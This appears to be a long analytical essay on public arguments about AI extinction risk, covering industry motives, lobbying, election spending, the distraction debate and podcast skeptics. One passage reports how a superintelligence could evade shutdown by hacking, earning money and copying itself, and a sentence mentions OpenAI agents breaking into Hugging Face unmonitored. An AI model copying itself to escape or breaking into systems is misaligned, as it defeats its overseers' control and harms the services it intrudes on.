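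David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, took up the investors' version. In November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors in effective altruism. They included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose organisation Open Philanthropy gave by far the most, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

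The donors did spend the money, but the polling doesn't show what it achieved, because China and the United States differ in too many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the donors' main concern. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, similarly found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Even if the donors set out to make Americans distrust AI, most of that distrust is about something other than extinction.

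The donations had a clearer effect on institutions. The Inquirer reports that, over about a decade, rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading influential institutions that the risk was serious. The spending produced a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. So Weiss-Blatt has good grounds for calling the movement "top down", at least in its early years. But donors who were right about the danger would have spent their money in much the same way.

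### What the argument could prove

Andreessen himself says it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". Some simple arithmetic shows why.

A reader might think, before hearing from any AI company, that there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. On that estimate, the danger would be serious in 10 of 100 similar situations. Honest but fallible company heads might warn the public in nine of those 10 and in 27 of the other 90. Nine of those 36 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise the reader's estimate to 25 percent.

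If warning is so profitable that company heads do it nine times out of ten whether or not the situation is serious, they warn in 9 of the 10 serious situations and 81 of the other 90. Of the 90 warnings in total, 9 come in serious situations. That is 10 percent, the same as the reader's estimate before hearing a warning. Evidence of self-interest can cancel the effect of a warning, but it can't push the estimate below what the rest of the evidence supports.

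By the same reasoning, a warning that harms the person who gives it deserves extra weight. If company heads would warn in half of serious situations but only one in twenty of the others, a warning should raise an estimated 10 percent chance that the situation is serious to about 53 percent.

Andreessen can't show that the danger is unreal just by pointing to the motives of the people who warn about it. He also argues that AI isn't alive and so doesn't want anything. This is close to Pinker's view that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, and it has the same weakness, since a system can pursue a high score without wanting anything in the human sense. The writer Alan Jacobs doesn't believe AI will kill everyone either, but in hostile notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, he complains that Andreessen promises to consider the arguments on their merits and then resorts to name-calling.

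Adelstein makes the corresponding point about Sacks. He told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". But he also cited AI developers who put the chance of extinction at a few percent, and the self-interest argument gives us reason to discount developers' opinions. How much to discount them depends on who warned, what they asked for and what they gave up.

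### Who warned before there was anything to sell

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed and more than seven years before ChatGPT, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while he was helping to set up OpenAI, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. The early date is some evidence that he was sincere, since he had no chatbot to advertise. But he could still have had something to gain, because an organisation with no product has an even greater need to impress donors and recruits.

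The self-interest argument is harder to apply to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They were the lead signatories of the 2023 statement, ahead of the company heads, and Hinton had resigned from Google that same month, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Bengio, a university professor, told Wong that with an existential risk "we may have one chance, and that's it". Both men were already among the most cited scientists in the world, which would weaken any reply from Andreessen that attention is also a reward. Even Wong, whose article is hostile to the statement, accepts that some signatories seemed sincere.

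Most heads of the richest technology companies played down the fear of extinction, though they would have had reason to encourage it if it were good for the technology business in general. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only head of one of the largest technology companies who had said explicitly that AI could wipe out humanity.

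This is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence against a narrower charge aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were much smaller than Amazon or Nvidia in 2023 and needed a dramatic story more, to attract money and staff.

Altman also became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. His public statements don't show whether he changed his mind as he learned more or dropped a story that had stopped being useful.

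### What the companies asked lawmakers for

The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the 2023 statement named no policy because its signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it. Some didn't even expect extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained after signing that he didn't think AI posed that risk, and that he had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, deserved serious attention without panic (Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*). A company head could therefore sign and still oppose any particular law, so the companies' lobbying is better evidence of what they wanted than the signatures are.

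California's Senate Bill 1047 was an early attempt, in 2024, to impose binding safety rules on the developers of the most powerful models. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Andreessen's theory doesn't explain their opposition well, because a company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors should have welcomed the bill, or at least tried to shape it. The critics' theory fits OpenAI better, because its head had asked for regulation in general a year before the company opposed this specific bill.

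Anthropic fits the investors' argument better. It gave about half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Opponents say the resulting rules would favour Anthropic over its rivals. The company replies that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. A rule that applies to everyone can still help the company that can comply most cheaply. But to prove the charge, Anthropic's opponents would have to name the rule and show that complying would cost Anthropic less than its rivals.

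### What the warnings cost

There is little evidence that company heads lost anything by warning of extinction in 2023, but the warnings may have hurt them later. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that AI leaders told people for years that AI might replace them or worse, then seemed baffled when people believed them. If the warnings turned the public against AI, they were bad advertising. That wouldn't show whether Altman intended them as advertising in 2023, since advertisements can fail.

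Employees who spoke out generally risked more. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over the priority it gave to safety. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements from leading AI companies between 2023 and September 2026. In one, in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A request to slow down their own employers is unlikely to be a sales tactic, though Andreessen could say that slower development benefits whichever company is ahead.

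Critics outside the companies faced a different kind of pressure in 2025, when OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, said in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics and seemed convinced that they were part of a conspiracy led by Musk.

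Suspicion of Musk has some basis. Weiss-Blatt noted that his foundation gave the Future of Life Institute €3.5 million of its €4 million budget in 2021, and he now runs xAI, a rival of OpenAI. But a plot to help Musk would presumably have spared xAI from criticism, and Steinhauser says much of the safety community is very critical of it.

### The critics' own interests

If people who earn money from work on AI's dangers deserve suspicion, as Andreessen argues, then so does Andreessen, an investor who earns money when AI companies grow. His firm, a16z, published the essay on its site. According to Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, the firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before that market collapsed. Sacks was also an investor. The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* quotes a New York Times investigation which found that some of his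 recommendations as an adviser went against national security advice and led colleagues to question his priorities.

Critics of the industry usually have less at stake. Whittaker and Bender would not obviously get richer if people stopped worrying about extinction, though academics and campaigners also compete for grants and attention. But Weiss-Blatt answered the warnings by quoting two Meta employees, including the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, without discussing what Meta stood to gain if the public worried less.

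Election spending is the clearest record of financial interest. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports light federal regulation. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them. The Leading the Future network says it raised $125 million in 2025, although its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly. The network also has a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to name its donors.

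The table compares Leading the Future with Public First, the network that Anthropic helps fund. The election figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the networks supplied some of the totals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Prominent donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
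| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, blamed AI "oligarchs" after he lost his primary in June 2026. But Public First had spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. The success rates aren't a fair comparison either, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely withdrew from the general election. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that in September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million.

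These sums make it hard to present either side as disinterested. They are also the best evidence for the critics' version, because while OpenAI's chief executive was known for asking Congress to regulate AI, its president, Brockman, was spending millions to elect people who would regulate it lightly. However, Brockman gave his own money, and he and the chief executive may disagree about regulation.

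Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that he thought many safety advocates were "too cozy" with AI companies and reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. He denied that advocates raise the alarm to help those companies. If he is right, self-interest has made some advocates' proposals too mild, but that does not make their warnings false.

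### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, and others in the industry blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". Some evidence suggested a connection. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The suspect had also joined PauseAI's chat server and written about 30 messages there.

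Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member, recorded an emergency episode of his show to answer the accusation. He called the attack, and a reported shooting at or near the house soon afterwards, "extremely unacceptable". He said that when the suspect had hinted at taking matters into his own hands, other members had told him clearly that they didn't do that. Shapira was describing the messages from memory, and he had an obvious interest in defending the group.

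Much of the episode was about an article Yudkowsky wrote for Time in March 2023. He called for an international treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, and said governments should be willing to enforce it with airstrikes on data centres that broke the rules. Within months, Andreessen had cited the article as proof that the movement was "already calling for physical violence". Shapira's guest, the investor and data engineer Steven Balik, called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" for mentioning airstrikes. Shapira replied that any treaty needs enforcement, and that force used by governments as a last resort is nothing like an attack on somebody's home.

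Shapira is right about what the article proposed. Many people support armies and arms treaties without thinking that private citizens may throw firebombs. But Lehane's complaint was about the effect of the rhetoric, and some readers may ignore a distinction that an article draws carefully. Someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill his family may decide that ordinary morality no longer applies. Advocates can reduce that risk by condemning violence plainly and often, as PauseAI's members apparently did. We can't tell from one attacker's reading list how much the rhetoric contributed, or whether he would have attacked someone anyway.

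Blaming the rhetoric also creates a problem for OpenAI because, as Gizmodo pointed out, Altman himself had signed the letter about the "risk of extinction" and warned that people could use AI to design new pathogens. Gizmodo argued that anyone who believed him would have to ask what they could do about the danger. Balik, who thinks language models have more or less reached their limit, told Shapira that OpenAI and its competitors should give up the "magical thinking" in their public messages and explain in practical terms what they are building and who benefits.

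## 2023 to 2025: the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Warnings of extinction, even if sincere, could do harm by drawing attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. This distraction argument is older than ChatGPT. In her June 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She said the warnings of Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and inspired many conferences, while developers were building sexism and racism into software that affects people at work and in court. Later that year Crawford and Calo (2016), who had helped organise four workshops on AI with the White House, argued in Nature that fears about the future were distracting researchers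 too.

### The reply to the pause letter

The argument became much better known in March 2023. Three days after the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023) published a reply by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, "Stochastic Parrots".

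They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as ways to distinguish synthetic media from real media, but said it addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They listed the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces prejudice and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI output, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers.

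The reply blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, added to the list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* added environmental damage, citing an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

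These harms have identifiable victims, and taking them seriously doesn't require predictions. In one American case, police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software wrongly flagged her as a carjacking suspect. The critics also proposed remedies. DAIR wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products generate.

In June 2023 the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* suggested two ways that warnings about extinction might make present harms worse. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. The second is that the idea lets executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of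 AI, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

### The argument, premise by premise

Torben Swoboda and six co-authors turned these complaints into a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't a neutral referee's report on critics of that institute. Its version of the argument is fair, however:

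1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and his co-authors ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

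Funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and alarmed safety advocates at the same time. That probably accounts for most of the money, though neither side has measured whether the warnings added to it. It is a weaker answer to Nature's point about rivalry between countries, because governments may respond to claims of overwhelming power differently from investors. And if the warnings did attract money, they could increase present harms by putting more AI into use, even if they distracted nobody.

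On executives, the paper points out that academics, politicians and charities also signed the 2023 statement, and that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have long dominated policy debates, usually while playing down risks. So AI executives probably owe their prominence to money and power. This is convincing about access, since the head of OpenAI could expect a Senate hearing whatever he said about extinction, but it doesn't answer Kak's complaint about expertise. The people who run AI laboratories look like the natural experts if the main danger is a future system that only a few laboratories can build, but workers and labour lawyers know more if it is wage theft.

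There is little evidence about how companies frame the discussion. The paper cites Google's reaction in February 2024, when its Gemini image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. The paper also cites whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI's restrictive agreements kept staff from telling regulators about safety risks. That complaint counts against the view that OpenAI wanted as much talk of danger as possible. The Google case shows only that a company will respond to public embarrassment, not that it would invite regulation of bias. On the other side, Hanna and Bender cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. They called the commitments "toothless" and said that these hinted at a theoretical apocalypse rather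 than emphasising real harms.

The paper is most persuasive about legislation. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. If politicians had been preoccupied with extinction, he should have done the reverse. Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Still, these are only a few examples, not a random sample.

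Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. The paper compares it to a climate summit, where delegates naturally discuss global warming before habitat loss. The comparison may justify the agenda, but it also implies, as critics said, that time was limited and extinction got priority.

The second premise is harder to defend than the first, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. Swoboda and his co-authors rely here on a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who reported that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still receiving money. These findings refute the claim that the public forgot about present harms.

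A rise in coverage of present harms doesn't rule out distraction. If newspapers printed 100 stories about AI's dangers one year, 80 of them about present harms, and 300 the next, 180 of them about present harms, coverage of present harms would more than double, but its share would fall from 80 to 60 percent. We couldn't tell from either figure how many such stories the newspapers would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

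The paper accepts that the warnings could cause some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. So the paper's objections refute the claim that talk of extinction has pushed present harms off the agenda, but they don't settle whether present harms get less attention than they otherwise would.

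### Why not worry about both?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks anyone who has to choose between the two kinds of risk has already made a mistake. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies to the Nature editorial with a rule from risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price wants a risk no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which is about 1 in 10 million.

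A rule like this seems to let anyone stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry about tiny probabilities, but says the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". His argument therefore depends on expert estimates that many critics don't trust. If he is right, DAIR, which called the "powerful digital minds" imaginary, would need to be extremely confident of that to justify ignoring them. Price's rule doesn't specify how a government should divide its budget, so someone who accepts it can still think that extinction gets too large a share.

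Doctoral students Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction threats. One could take this further and ask why anyone needs to study superintelligence at all.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls this further step the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings, such as careless design, reckless use or short-sighted regulation. We already have good reasons to correct these failings, and correcting them would also reduce the danger of extinction, so there is little need to spend much on stories about machines taking over.

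The paper replies that we may have to study the extreme cases to learn which failings matter most. It also describes a case where researchers each act sensibly but their discoveries are dangerous when combined. A defender of the argument could call this failure to coordinate another human failing, but by that definition every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. These are good reasons not to neglect extinction research altogether. The argument's practical advice is still sound for many risks, since ordinary care would make both a biased hiring system and a leaked recipe for a pathogen less likely.

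Another argument for concentrating on the present is that there may be plenty of time to act later. The paper calls this the checkpoints argument. Pinker gave a very short version, saying the way to deal with a "Doomsday Computer" was not to build one. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and three co-authors in Noema, argued at greater length that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would want to keep us alive until machines ran the whole economy. People could change course at many points before then. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

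Swoboda and his co-authors answer that a superintelligence could gain access to weapons by hacking, earn money on financial markets and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the better time to stop is before anyone builds such a system, but they doubt that companies would recognise that point or agree to stop. No leading laboratory adopted the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

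Their answer to Schmidt succeeds partly by definition, because a superintelligence is assumed to be better than people at everything that would help it escape. Weaker systems would reach some of the same checkpoints first, and might fail where people could see them. But that requires someone to be monitoring them, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring its agents when they broke into Hugging Face.

### What alarming headlines did to readers

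Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in all. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

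Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

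The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

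| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
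| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the changes should have been negative. Six of the seven were positive, though only one was clearly different from zero. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. That makes such an effect less likely among Americans, but half the people in the second experiment were British and nobody in the third was, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

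Across all groups in the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. Someone who took extinction literally would presumably rate its impact far above that of biased software, so some participants may not have pictured the end of humanity when they answered.

The article's title slightly overstates its results, which the authors summarise more carefully as no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Some opponents of the distraction argument went much further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong, cited the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply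 is not true".

The experiments can't prove that extinction warnings don't distract institutions from present harms, because survey respondents don't have to choose between the two. A respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but an editor with one front page or a committee with ten hearings has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with months of news.

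### News coverage, legislation and money

The best figures on institutions cover the news media. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to find 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and to categorize those effects. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles, more than environmental damage (1.9 percent) but less than discrimination and bias (13 percent), privacy (13.6 percent) and economic risks (about 25 percent).

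Extinction didn't dominate the news in this period, at least by number of articles. The figures are rough, because the model's classifications often differed from those of human coders, and because paywalls and missing pages meant the researchers couldn't access roughly three-quarters of the articles they had selected. They also dropped a category for power because the model classified it badly, so the study doesn't measure one of the harms on DAIR's list. The totals cover almost three years, so they can't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer when stories about extinction became more common.

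A story can also have more influence than its share of the coverage suggests. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that books like Bostrom's contain wonderful stories that make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt has likewise complained of journalism that emphasizes possible extinction and diverts attention from current problems. The Nieman Lab article that describes her complaint also cites research that found AI coverage isn't mostly negative.

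The same team looked more closely at American outlets in a study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). When right-wing outlets wrote about the safety and failures of AI systems, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 25.7 percent of right-wing outlets' articles, compared with 36.7 percent on the left, which fits the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms. But right-wing outlets also had the highest share of articles on discrimination and toxic content (36.1 percent), often because they thought AI was biased against conservatives. Politics therefore seems to explain their coverage better than the idea that attention to extinction leaves less for present harms.

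Another study supports a different part of DAIR's case. Researchers at Manchester and Groningen examined AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, and found a recurring assumption of "open-ended technological inevitability" (University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*). DAIR had criticized the pause letter for making the same assumption. It said the race to build bigger systems was a set of decisions made for profit, and that regulation could change those decisions.

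There is much less evidence about legislation. Newsom's bills and Biden's order show that politicians continued to act on present harms, but nobody appears to have systematically counted how many hearings, bills or regulators' hours went to each kind of risk before and after the 2023 warnings. The effect on research funding is just as uncertain. Effective altruist donors who funded work on existential risk took money away from research on discrimination only if they would otherwise have funded that research, and many would probably have given to other causes.

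The distraction argument holds up only as a claim about institutions with limited time. A summit or regulator that spends an hour on superintelligence could have spent it on wrongful arrests or stolen wages, for which the evidence and many of the remedies already exist. Politicians may also find the distant danger more convenient, because they can announce concern about it without imposing any rules on the products companies sell now. Arc Digital made this case in October 2026, after the resignation at Anthropic. It granted that existential risk deserves some attention, but said that "apocalyptic fantasies can be a useful distraction" for anyone who opposes proven ways of dealing with disruptive technology.

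Even this version needs the further premise that an hour on superintelligence does less good than an hour on wrongful arrests. Someone who thinks there is a serious chance of extinction, and that work now could reduce it, will reject that premise and may say that talk of present harms distracts from extinction risk.

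## 2024 to mid-2026: podcasters and YouTubers who doubt what AI can do

Critics who call talk of extinction a waste of time have to explain why extinction is so unlikely, and many answer that AI doesn't work well enough to threaten humanity. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who had complained that such talk was a distraction, were already making this argument on a live stream before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2026 it had a regular audience on podcasts, newsletters and YouTube. Ed Zitron, its best-known broadcaster, also predicted that the AI industry would soon run out of money.

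### The shows

Bender and Hanna's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* began on 31 August 2022. It is named after an American television comedy whose hosts mock bad films, and Bender and Hanna mock writing about AI in the same way. They spent their first three episodes on one post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They stream the show on the live-video site Twitch and have also released it as a podcast since 31 May 2023. It had reached 69 episodes by December 2025.

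Bender and Hanna use mockery deliberately, which gave 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna* its title. Their book, *The AI Con*, published in May 2025, argues that "AI" is a marketing term for various kinds of automation, and that people should ask what exactly a product automates and who benefits. Bender and Hanna think that enthusiasts and people who fear extinction both mistakenly imagine AI as a single force with a will of its own. They haven't softened toward those who fear extinction, and their notes for a November 2026 episode refer to "AI safety" grifters.

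Zitron started his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, in 2020. It had 300 readers at first, according to Molloy (2025). According to a Wired profile quoted in Tsai's *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (2026), the newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers and Zitron's weekly podcast, *Better Offline*, had entered Spotify's top 20 for technology. Zitron says 55 to 60 percent of subscribers open each issue, which would be roughly 45,000 to 50,000 people. His articles are often longer than 10,000 words, and some are only for paying subscribers.

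Paris Marx hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* and writes the newsletter Disconnect, which is more political. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* quotes a description of AI as an ideological project that shifts authority from individuals toward centralised power. Someone can hold that view without thinking AI works badly, since a system that works well could centralise power faster.

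The comedian Adam Conover interviewed Zitron for 75 minutes in the YouTube video "The A.I. Bubble is Bursting with Ed Zitron", which was online by 3 July 2024. flabdablet (2024) copied the video's description to the forum MetaFilter in *How we suffer under big tech's "Rot Economy"*. According to the description, ChatGPT "burns obscene amounts of cash daily with little return". The description also includes the question of what will happen to the industry if AI is really so costly, unreliable and limited.

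More established outlets then featured Zitron. Ars Technica held a live conversation with him in October 2025. A month later, Bateman and Zitron (2025) debated the subject in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. On 9 June 2026, the news channel MS NOW posted a segment with Zitron on YouTube titled "Is the AI Boom About to COLLAPSE?"

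Longreads attributes part of Zitron's appeal to the promise that a powerful industry will finally get what it deserves. The security researcher Michał Zalewski argues more generally that crisp, angry opinions attract followers, while saying "there's some merit but also some hype to AI" does not. This is plausible, but people who predict extinction on YouTube benefit from the same preference.

### Text prediction, errors and money

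A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give Canberra 80 percent and Sydney 15 percent. If it chooses at random according to those probabilities, it will answer "Sydney" about one time in seven, in the same confident tone, and this procedure doesn't check the answer against a source.

In *Have We Reached Peak AI?* (March 2024), Zitron argued that AI models don't know anything and called them "mathematical behemoths generating a best guess" from training data. He concluded that their false statements, usually called hallucinations, are part of how they work and that companies "simply cannot fix them". He also argued that the models cost a great deal to run and had few uses that would cover the expense. He noted that large software companies were telling investors to expect little revenue from AI, and that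 in a year he had met only one person who used ChatGPT, a writer looking for synonyms.

If all of this is true, fear of extinction looks absurd. A system that can't reliably answer questions can't do a job without supervision, let alone carry out a plan against people trying to stop it. Academic skeptics argue this more carefully, but podcast listeners hear roughly this version.

The first step proves less than it seems to. According to The Philosophical Salon, Bender compared consulting a language model to consulting a Magic 8 Ball in a November 2024 lecture. A Magic 8 Ball is a toy that gives a random answer whatever the question. But a model that gives Canberra an 80 percent probability has learned something about Australia from its training, whether or not we call that understanding. How often the output works matters more to a customer or the victim of a cyberattack than whether the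 model understands it.

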